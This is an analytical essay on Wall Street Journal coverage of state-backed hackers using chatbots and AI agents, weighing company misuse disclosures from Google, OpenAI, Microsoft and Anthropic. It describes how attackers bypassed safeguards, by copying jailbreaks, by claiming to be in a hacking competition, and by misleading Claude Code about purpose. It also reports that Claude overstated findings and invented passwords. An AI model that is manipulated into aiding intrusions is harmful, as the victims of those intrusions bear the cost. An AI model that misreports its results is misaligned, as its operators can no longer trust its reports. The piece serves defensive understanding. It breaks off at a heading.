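# Robert McMillan's Wall Street Journal reporting on state-backed hackers and generative AI

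## McMillan's reporting and the company disclosures behind it

Robert McMillan is a reporter who covers computer security, hackers and privacy for *The Wall Street Journal* from its San Francisco bureau. Since January 2025, he and his colleagues have reported on how state-backed hackers use generative AI. These hackers work for a government or with its support, usually to spy. The AI they use is mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which produce text and computer code. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build these models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic find hackers among their users, close the accounts and publish reports, called misuse disclosures, on what the hackers were doing. How far readers can rely on the Journal's stories depends on how the companies produce these disclosures and what they leave out.

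McMillan had covered both hacking and AI before the two subjects merged. RSA Conference's short profile, *Robert McMillan*, lists cloud computing, business technology, bitcoin and artificial intelligence among his earlier subjects. His security reporting goes back further. In January 2009 he covered a hack that led the payments firm CheckFree to warn five million customers, according to Network World's archive page, *Robert McMillan*. IT World Canada's *Robert McMillan* includes an older piece about Terry Childs, a network administrator who was arrested for allegedly locking up the city of San Francisco's network and who refused to hand over the password.

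In 2022 McMillan hosted a Journal podcast, "Hack Me If You Can", about Dmitry Smilyanets, who managed one of the most notorious hacking teams to come out of Russia, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Introducing* (2022). McMillan had by then reported on cybercrime for more than 20 years without meeting a criminal hacker face to face, according to the notes to The Wall Street Journal's *Hack Me If You Can, Part 1* (2022). Reporters covering state-backed hackers' use of chatbots seldom get to interview the hackers, so they rely mostly on what the chatbot's maker discloses.

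### The stories

Most of the coverage is in three Journal stories. Dustin Volz and McMillan wrote the first, published on 29 January 2025. Slashdot's *Chinese and Iranian Hackers Are Using US AI Products To Bolster Cyberattacks* preserves its headline. The story's main source was a Google report on hacking groups that used the company's Gemini chatbot.

The second, The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks*, came out on 13 November 2025. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* credits the Journal with covering Anthropic's findings first. In this case, the hackers used Claude as an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a series of steps itself. The story became famous for the automation share, the part of an operation's steps that AI carried out, which Anthropic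 put at 80% to 90%.

The third story, on 11 December 2025, covered an academic paper and did not depend on a misuse disclosure. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans* (2025), the paper compared AI agents with penetration testers, whom organisations pay to look for security flaws in their own networks.

Only the first of these stories is certainly McMillan's. The AI Incident Database's copy of the November story has no byline, and Stanford's notice of the December one leaves the author field blank, so it is safer to credit both to the newspaper. McMillan also reported in this period on a Disney employee who downloaded an AI tool to help with work (*A Disney Worker, an AI Tool and the Hack That Ruined His*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). In that case the hacker got in through the AI tool, which is a different problem from a hacker using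 a chatbot as an assistant.

### How a disclosure comes about: February 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI set the precedent for the disclosures behind the January and November stories on 14 February 2024, when they jointly announced that they had cut off five state-backed groups. Microsoft gave the technical detail in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), and OpenAI published a shorter account, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Together, the two posts show most of the procedure.

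A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see which account sent a request, what the request was and which internet address it came from, but it can't tell from this alone whether the person typing works for a foreign intelligence service. Microsoft could help because it sells security services as well as software and tracks more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states. It knew some of the servers those groups worked from. Its analysts collected the AI activity coming from those servers and passed it as a lead to OpenAI, which looked for matching use on its own platform.

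Investigators then read what the accounts had been asking. OpenAI said its teams use the company's own models for part of this work, to pursue leads and assess an adversary's goals. Context matters because a question about satellite communication could come from any engineering student, but it is more suspicious when it comes from a server that Russian military intelligence uses.

The next step is attribution, a judgement about who was behind the activity, given with a stated degree of confidence. In a case like this one, it relies largely on the earlier work that tied the server to the group, and the link between the chatbot account and the group is only as reliable as that work. Volz and McMillan noted that China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all generally denied American hacking allegations.

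Once a company decides who is responsible, it closes the accounts, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with all those they had identified. This is a weak remedy because a banned user can return under a new account. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said a probably Russian propaganda operation had done this.

Last, the company tells others what it found. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* summarised the principles Microsoft published the same day. One commits Microsoft to warning another AI provider when it detects hackers on that provider's service, and to sharing enough data for the provider to verify the finding. The public gets much less, mostly a description of each group and the kinds of requests it made.

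The five groups carry Microsoft's code names, in which the second word indicates the country.

| Group, with other names for it | Government link | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Fancy Bear, APT28) | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communication protocols and radar imaging; basic scripts for handling files and data |
| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; drafting phishing messages; understanding known software flaws |
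| Crimson Sandstorm (Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten) | Iran, with a probable connection to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways to switch off antivirus software and avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon (Aquatic Panda, RedHotel) | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging and scripts; translation and phishing text; commands for use after a break-in |
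| Salmon Typhoon (APT4, Maverick Panda) | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code; ways to hide processes on a computer |

Phishing, which appears in three of the five rows, means sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up a password or installing malicious software. Crimson Sandstorm used a model to write one email pretending to be from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Emerald Sleet asked about "Follina", an already public flaw in a Microsoft support tool. Asking about a known flaw is very different from discovering a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so that no fix exists when attackers first use it. Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked malicious, and the model refused.

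The groups were already doing this kind of work. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 impersonating universities and charities to get foreign-policy experts to write back, and a chatbot that drafts fluent English would help with that. Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", an early statement of the view that AI helps hackers do familiar tasks faster without giving them new abilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. Outside security experts had earlier helped it test GPT-4, then its leading model, and found that the model added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what attackers could already do with public tools that use no AI.

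The companies also reported that they had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. Microsoft and OpenAI could vouch only for their own systems, and they described the five groups as a sample. Few security professionals were surprised that the groups were using the models. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, told Bajak (2024) for *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, the Associated Press report of that day.

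The finding is long out of date as a description of the present. In September 2026, Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) covered a new Anthropic disclosure that included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex. The breached systems included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The procedure for making a disclosure has changed less, and its weaknesses remain.

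### What the companies cannot see or do not publish

If a hacker has a chatbot write a phishing email, the AI company can see the draft but not the recipient's inbox, so it usually can't tell whether anyone sent the email or fell for it. The wording of the February 2024 posts reflects this limited evidence. OpenAI wrote of content "likely for use in" phishing campaigns.

When an AI agent runs the hacking tools itself, the results pass through the model, so the AI company can follow the break-in as it happens. But part of that record is text the model wrote about its actions, and models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes wrote that it had got into an internal system when it hadn't. Investigators therefore also need evidence from the victim's network to establish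 what the hackers took.

AI companies also can't see what hackers do with rival models. In its February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI described users, apparently from China, who seemed to have used or tried to use both its models and those of another American laboratory. By October it was finding this increasingly often, and in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) it wrote that hackers and propagandists may use different models at different points in their work. Each company then sees only part of the operation. No company sees any of it when hackers download an open-source model, remove its restrictions and run it on their own machines, and the Journal reported in November 2025 that hackers often use open-source tools. So any count of groups in a disclosure is a minimum. Google's count of more than 20 Chinese groups and 10 Iranian ones on Gemini,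 which Fortune (2025) repeated, includes only the users Google recognised.

These gaps come with the companies' position, but the companies chose to leave others. Security firms that expose a hacking group commonly publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as server addresses or file fingerprints. Bitdefender did so in 2026 for SilkParasite, a group that had used AI to develop malicious software faster, as Lawfare noted. Anyone running a network could search their own logs for those traces to check the finding. Microsoft and OpenAI published nothing comparable in February 2024. They did not disclose server addresses, prompts or the number of accounts.

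Anthropic also disclosed little in November 2025. It told the Journal that it had detected roughly 30 targets, but it named none of them and would not say whether they included any part of the US government. It based its attribution to China on the digital infrastructure the hackers used "as well as other clues". In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, an outside analyst praised the company's transparency but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it had identified the attackers as Chinese-backed and which organisations they had hit. There can be decent reasons to withhold such details, since victims may not want the attention and a detailed account of how Anthropic catches hackers would help others avoid being caught. Without those details, though, outside readers have only the company's word for the claim.

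### Why companies publish at all

The companies say they disclose these cases for the public good. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the report behind the November story, presents the case as a way to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their own defences. There is no need to doubt this, since defenders can't prepare for a technique that nobody has described, and a company that reveals hackers got past its safeguards is admitting a failure it could have kept quiet.

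But disclosure also benefits the companies as marketing. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Jones (2025) wrote in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, "When it comes to AI marketing, the more apocalyptic the better." She argued that Chinese spies flatter Anthropic when they choose Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek. Microsoft mentioned its own security product, Copilot for Security, in its February 2024 post.

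Some of the benefit is political. A month after the Claude disclosure, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for catastrophic risks, was due to speak at a congressional hearing on AI hacking. His prepared remarks urged lawmakers to restrict adversaries' access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, according to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025). Anthropic may well be right about chips, but its disclosure was also evidence for a policy it was promoting.

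AI companies can also have an incentive to play down the danger. In February 2024, the conclusion that GPT-4 gave hackers little they didn't already have suited OpenAI, which was selling GPT-4. A company's interest is therefore a poor guide to whether it has exaggerated or played down the danger, so each claim has to be judged on its evidence.

That evidence has to show who did it, what the AI added, and what harm followed. The attribution needs grounds that someone outside the company can examine. A list of the hackers' requests isn't enough to show what the AI added, because the useful comparison is with what the same group could have done without the model. Harm is usually the hardest for an AI company to show, since any damage is on somebody else's network.

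## The view that chatbots only made state hackers faster

In the earliest of the Journal's three stories, Volz and McMillan wrote mostly about what AI added to hacking, and they reported that it made hackers faster rather than giving them new abilities. The story ran in January 2025 under the headline "Chinese and Iranian Hackers Are Using U.S. AI Products to Bolster Cyberattacks". It reported that dozens of hacking groups in more than 20 countries had turned to Google's Gemini chatbot over the previous year for help writing malicious code, finding publicly known software flaws and researching organisations to attack. Groups tied to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea appeared to treat Gemini "more as a research assistant than a strategic asset".

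The reporters credited US officials as well as "new security research" in their first sentence, but the details in the opening paragraphs come from Google, and the reporters attribute no particular finding there to the officials. Separate evidence from the officials would have made the story less dependent on one company.

Volz and McMillan also tied the findings to that week's alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model seemed to rival the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. They wrote that DeepSeek had upended assumptions about China's progress in the AI race. That alarm explains why the story felt urgent, but it has little to do with Google's findings. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research covered 2024, and the hackers in it used an American product.

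### What Google found

The source was Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which came out the same day. Google's analysts matched technical traces of government-backed groups they already tracked to activity on Gemini, then read the prompts, using a language model for part of the reading. They looked for new kinds of attack that depended on AI and found none. They concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

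The countries used Gemini differently. More than ten Iranian groups used it, and together they were the heaviest users. One of them, APT42, specialised in phishing and accounted for over 30% of the Iranian activity. It researched defence experts, wrote messages tailored to an American defence organisation and asked for translations in fluent English. Google counted more than 20 Chinese groups, whose questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to save time. One asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network. That is a normal request from an administrator, but the answer would also help a spy who has already broken in.

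Nine North Korean groups used Gemini, and some of their requests had little to do with hacking. They drafted cover letters, asked about average salaries and looked into jobs on LinkedIn. Google linked this to a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take remote jobs at Western companies under false names and send their wages to the regime. Only three Russian groups used Gemini, and most of what they did looked harmless. Google's analysts didn't know why, but they suggested that the Russians might be avoiding Western platforms where someone could watch them, running models on their own machines, or using a different Western chatbot.

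Gemini refused many of the more openly malicious requests. Some hackers tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, which they had copied from public websites. One group tried this to get a program for flooding a website with traffic, and gave up when Gemini refused. Others failed to get useful advice on phishing Gmail users or getting round Google's account checks, and a Chinese group failed to get help taking apart a security product called Carbon Black. But Gemini did give a North Korean group short, simple pieces of code meant to help malware hide by detecting a virtual machine, a kind of isolated environment in which analysts open suspicious files.

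Google's conclusion was reasonable given its evidence, but that evidence was narrow. The analysts studied the Gemini web application, where people type questions and read answers. Hackers can also write software that queries a model directly, which a study of the web application wouldn't reveal. Google also looked for new techniques and did not measure whether the groups were attacking more people.

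### The headline and the fourth paragraph

The Journal's headline used the phrase "Bolster Cyberattacks", and its opening sentence described hackers bolstering attacks on "U.S. and global targets". Both suggest that attacks had become stronger, but Google had mostly seen requests and had little evidence of what came of them. Its closest link between prompts and attacks was a North Korean group that asked about organisations it had also targeted in campaigns Google had already disrupted.

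Volz and McMillan corrected this impression in the fourth paragraph, after the passage on DeepSeek, by writing that the hackers wanted to boost productivity "rather than to develop fearsome new hacking techniques". That is a fair summary of Google's conclusion. They were also careful in the second paragraph to specify "publicly known" vulnerabilities. Their one remaining overstatement was to list Russia with the other three countries as using Gemini to support hacking, without noting that most of the Russian use had looked benign.

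Other outlets presented the same material differently. Fortune's *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) included the qualification in its headline, so people who read only the headline would have got the main point. Voice of America's *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says* had a sober headline, but its first sentence described hackers using Gemini to "supercharge cyberattacks against targets in the United States". The Journal's body text was better than Voice of America's opening sentence, but its headline was worse than Fortune's.

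### Is faster work a small change?

Those who see AI as a productivity aid start from the skill state hackers already had. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that they had long had the advantage without AI, and pointed to China's persistent access to American systems. A group that can already break into a government network gains little from a chatbot that explains error messages. Much of the information the hackers got from Gemini could also be found with a web search. When North Koreans asked about South Korean nuclear plants, for instance, they got public information. For skilled hackers, Google compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made hacking toolkits that attackers were using well before chatbots. Microsoft and OpenAI had reached much the same view in February 2024, based on different users and different models.

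Spies also have less use for speed than criminals do, as John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, pointed out in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle*. An espionage group wants to stay in a network unnoticed, and an AI agent that works fast may be easier to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal groups more than states, on average.

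The main objection is that faster routine work can mean more attacks. Suppose a team spends four hours researching and writing to each target and one hour on everything else. If a chatbot cuts the four hours to one, the team can approach two and a half times as many people with methods it already had. Phishing depends heavily on research and writing, the tasks these groups were bringing to Gemini. The gain would be much smaller if most of the time went to something else, such as reading stolen documents. Google had conceded in January 2025 that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume".

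"New" can also mean new to everyone or new to one group. Google was asking whether hackers had invented something nobody had done before, and it would count a group learning to do what others already could as productivity. In November 2025 it described a suspected Chinese hacker who used Gemini to work on unfamiliar cloud systems, and a North Korean group that used it to write excuses in Spanish for missing meetings. Google classed both as productivity, though these may well have been new abilities for the hackers themselves.

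### How the view fared in Google's later reports

Google qualified its verdict nine months after the Journal's story. Google Threat Intelligence Group announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 5 November 2025, that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" but were deploying new AI-enabled malware. The main example was PROMPTSTEAL, which Google had found the Russian group APT28 using against Ukraine in June.

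PROMPTSTEAL poses as a program for generating images. While the victim types descriptions of pictures, the malware sends two requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The first is for a one-line set of Windows commands that will collect details of the computer and its network. The second is for commands to copy office documents and PDFs into a folder. The malware runs the commands it receives without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

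Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation, but the technique's benefit was modest. Any competent programmer can write commands that copy documents into a folder, and APT28 could have built them into the malware. Leaving them out may make the program harder for antivirus software to recognise, but the theft itself was ordinary. Another of the new programs, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, but it was still in testing and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device.

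The rest of the November report fits the older view better than its opening does. Google said much of what Chinese, North Korean and Iranian groups had asked Gemini for was similar to what it had found in January. The safeguards looked weaker, though. Gemini refused to identify flaws in a system that a China-linked hacker had broken into, then gave useful help when the hacker claimed to be playing in a hacking competition, an excuse the hacker kept using. An Iranian group that relied on the chatbot pasted in a script containing its server address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

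Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, provided a previously missing link between a prompt and an attack. A group that Google had not tied to any country used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group also used Gemini to research people in Pakistan, and similar targets later appeared in its operations.

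By February, hackers were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, and Google called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups' research, targeting and phishing. Google still saw no breakthrough capabilities. CyberScoop described Gemini as one tool among many in nearly all cases. Google had found no state group using it to automate most of an attack, although Anthropic had reported a case of this with Claude the previous November. The evidence strengthened the objection about volume, since Google said AI let attackers move from research to targeting "at a faster pace and broader scope", but it left the claim that chatbots gave hackers no new abilities mostly intact.

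Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, contradicted the claim about abilities. It described criminals who had a zero-day that Google believed they had developed with AI. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web, let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check, because a developer had written an exception into the code based on a wrong assumption about what could be trusted.

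Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. The program was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had made up. Those features are good evidence that AI wrote the program, but they don't show whether it helped find the flaw. Google's case for that depended more on the kind of mistake involved. Automated scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and tend to miss code that runs properly but contradicts its author's intention. Language models are good at detecting such contradictions. The argument is plausible, though a human expert could have noticed the same thing.

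The harm was limited. The criminals had planned to use the flaw on a large scale, but Google told the software's maker about it and may have stopped them in time. Their own mistakes probably also got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). O'Brien's *'It's here'* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reported that Google had no evidence of a link to a hostile government. Google didn't name the AI model, saying only that it was most likely neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

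So the zero-day alone doesn't show that state hackers were using AI for more than working faster. Two other cases in the May report are stronger evidence. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code for exploiting them, and Google judged that the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". In this case, the extra volume was itself a new ability. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose their own tools as they searched for weaknesses, with little human direction.

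The productivity-aid view therefore stopped fitting Google's evidence in May 2026, although hackers' most common use of AI that month was still research and troubleshooting, much like everyone else's. The judgement Volz and McMillan reported in January 2025 was sound for the year it covered, and became wrong only if treated as a lasting rule about what AI could do.

Google's later findings depart further from this view. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the company in September 2026 described attackers whose AI agents compromised a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass password-theft campaign, all in under six hours. In November it reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares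 software before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw the fix reveals, writes an exploit and launches it. Google named no group or state behind the operation.

Otto also said Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if AI were producing more attacks, but the totals don't separate flaws that hackers found with AI from those they found without it, or flaws used by spies from those used by criminals.

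## The claim that Claude ran most of an espionage campaign

Anthropic described a case that went beyond the productivity-aid view six months before Google's evidence did in May 2026. On 13 November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate break-ins at major corporations and foreign governments that September. McMillan's part in the story is unconfirmed. Hackers had for years used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails, and a week earlier Google had described Russian malware that queried a model during an attack. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the September campaign.

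Klein told the Journal that the hackers launched their attacks "literally with the click of a button". They stepped in at a few points to tell Claude to continue, to stop, or to check a result that looked wrong. Anthropic detected roughly 30 targets. As many as four of the break-ins succeeded before it blocked their accounts, and in some of those the hackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic said the hackers had not broken into any part of the US government.

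### How the campaign worked

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can write and run software. According to Anthropic's full report, they built a program that split each attack into small jobs, gave these to several copies of Claude at once, connected Claude to hacking tools and kept track of progress. Claude's safeguards should have made it refuse, but the hackers got past them by misleading Claude about the purpose of the work. A person still had to approve the main steps.

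| Stage | What Claude did | What the human operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Entered the target |
| Survey | Mapped the systems of several organisations at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Break-in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them (1 to 4 hours) | Approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
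| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Records | Wrote up each stage | Could resume the work later or hand it to a colleague |

The times come from two examples in the report. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams once they had what they wanted, which would fit a plan to stay in a network for a long time.

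### The Journal's qualifications

The Journal reported that the attacks were not fully autonomous, because Claude exaggerated what it had achieved and people had to check. Anthropic's full report is just as frank, stating that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The shorter summary on Anthropic's website is milder, stating that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and hallucinated "occasionally". Journal readers therefore got a better idea of this problem than people who read only the company's summary.

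The story also said that Anthropic had not named the victims. The full report describes them only as technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It mentions a "handful" of successful intrusions, so the Journal's figure of up to four is more precise. Other coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise the most useful account of the dispute, began by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

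China's embassy in Washington told the Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. The foreign ministry in Beijing said Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story published in Malaysia by The Star, called the claim "refuted by China", though China had only denied it.

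Besides Google's malware finding, the Journal cited evidence from one other outside investigator, the security firm Volexity. That summer, Volexity had found China-backed hackers using language models to choose targets and write phishing emails and malware. The hackers were attacking corporations, research institutions and nongovernmental organisations. "AI is empowering the threat actor to do more, quicker," Volexity's president, Steven Adair, told the Journal. This supports the story's claim that hackers were automating more of their work well. But Volexity was describing a different campaign, in which AI did only parts of the job, so its findings can't confirm what Anthropic said about Claude.

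### What the 80% to 90% measures

In its full report, Anthropic wrote that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of "tactical" work, an estimate based on the pace of activity and the number and patterns of requests. Its website summary applied the figure to "the campaign", and the Journal applied it to "the attack". Tactical work doesn't include choosing the targets or building the framework, so the human share would be larger if those tasks counted, but Anthropic didn't publish enough to work out by how much.

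Claude's share of the work also depends on whether one measures effort, time or decisions. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In the two examples that give times, the human operator's minutes make up only about 3% to 5% of the total, if the shortest human times are paired with the shortest AI times and the longest with the longest. People look much more important if one counts decisions. Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign, including whether to attack at all and what to steal.

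Suppose an operation takes 1,000 steps and AI carries out 900 of them, an automation share of 90%. Most of those 900 steps might be routine checks of which computers respond and which passwords work. The 100 human steps might include picking the victim, noticing that Claude has invented a password, and deciding which files are worth taking. Any of these could decide whether the operation succeeds. The share can also rise without helping the hackers. If the AI tries another 1,000 passwords and none works, it has done 1,900 of 2,000 steps, and the share is 95%.

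Anthropic's website summary originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, Anthropic also corrected this figure, to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing instructions, so it is decent evidence that Claude was working through long sequences unaided, though not that it did the work well.

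The share of a campaign that is automated is more useful as a measure of the labour saved. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, though he still considered a human operator necessary. If one person with Claude can do the work of ten, a spy agency with the same staff can run many more operations, even if each one still needs a human operator.

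### The objections and Anthropic's replies

Security researchers began to dispute the report within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public.

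A reader commenting on *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, questioned how useful public indicators would have been when the hackers had mostly used widely available tools. That is a fair point about file fingerprints, since many legitimate testers use the same programs, but the addresses of the hackers' servers would have been more distinctive. Klein's private sharing may well have protected some organisations, but Beaumont's complaint is still valid because it did not let anyone else check the claim.

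Attribution was just as hard to check. Klein's main reasons for blaming China were that the servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-backed groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. He told CyberScoop that the hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more he could not disclose. The overlap in servers is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders couldn't examine it. The working hours are weak evidence, because they are easy to fake and other countries share China's time zone. They also make the campaign sound less autonomous, because a system that needed people only occasionally could have done more of its work at night.

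Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would choose Claude, because they could have used a private model and an American AI company was likely to catch them. She suggested that they "did want to be seen", perhaps as a message to Washington. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that they found Claude useful enough to accept the risk. Google had already counted more than 20 Chinese groups using Gemini, so hackers from China were evidently willing to take that risk when an American product was useful.

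Beaumont's other objection was that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the hackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers, and that their own programming went into connecting the tools to Claude. The Journal's story left this out. Anthropic thought the use of common tools made the campaign more concerning, because less skilled groups could copy the method. Beaumont was right that defenders already knew how to detect the tools, but they could still struggle with a larger number of attacks.

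It remains unclear how much of the work ordinary automation could have done without a language model. Hackers were running automated scanners long before Claude. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case, but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, which Anthropic has not published for this campaign. Her objection is the most damaging to the claim that AI made the difference.

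Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the hackers could have got so much out of the model. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats his remark to Ars Technica, in which he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users don't get such results. But the 90% figure is the share of the work that was automated, so Claude could do that much and still get many of the steps wrong. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its results. The hackers also weren't the only people who could get a model to do this kind of work. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

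The phrase "click of a button" also leaves out a lot of preparation. Klein acknowledged this to CyberScoop: "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework." People first had to write the software, set up the servers and connect Claude to each tool. They could then reuse the framework for multiple targets, which would reduce the work per target. Even the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, which calls the case the dawn of a new era, says that people were monitoring the agents' work.

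Other critics attacked Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. In written testimony to Congress that December, Anthropic's Logan Graham cited the case as "the first indicator of a future" in which AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, Axios reported.

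LeCun's employer competed with Anthropic and had its own interest in how Congress regulated AI. More importantly, Anthropic volunteered several facts that made the story less impressive, including Claude's false reports and the small number of successful break-ins. A company interested only in marketing would probably have left those out.

### The same case on the opinion page

Ten days after the news story, the Journal's opinion section published *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (Turkel, 2025). Nury Turkel, a lawyer who specialises in export controls and sanctions, repeated the main figures accurately and noted that Claude had fabricated results. He called the hackers "likely Chinese" in his first sentence, but then dropped the "likely" and wrote that Beijing was "unleashing AI for intelligence collection". He didn't mention the embassy's denial, which the news story had quoted,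 or the researchers' objections, which had been public for more than a week.

*The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* also includes claims that go beyond Anthropic's evidence. Turkel wrote that every malicious query "becomes training data for China's systems", which nothing in Anthropic's report supports. He concluded that "the weapons fire themselves now", although in Anthropic's account a person approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The news story was much more careful. In it, Klein described both the human decisions and the model's mistakes.

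Turkel's proposals were better than his description of the attack. He wanted companies to disclose misuse of their AI within 72 hours and to share forensic evidence that would help others detect similar intrusions. He also praised Anthropic's transparency as a standard for the industry. But Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and published its report two months later, without the forensic evidence he wanted. Its public disclosure would not have met his proposed requirements, although it had notified affected organisations and the authorities earlier.

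### The September 2026 report

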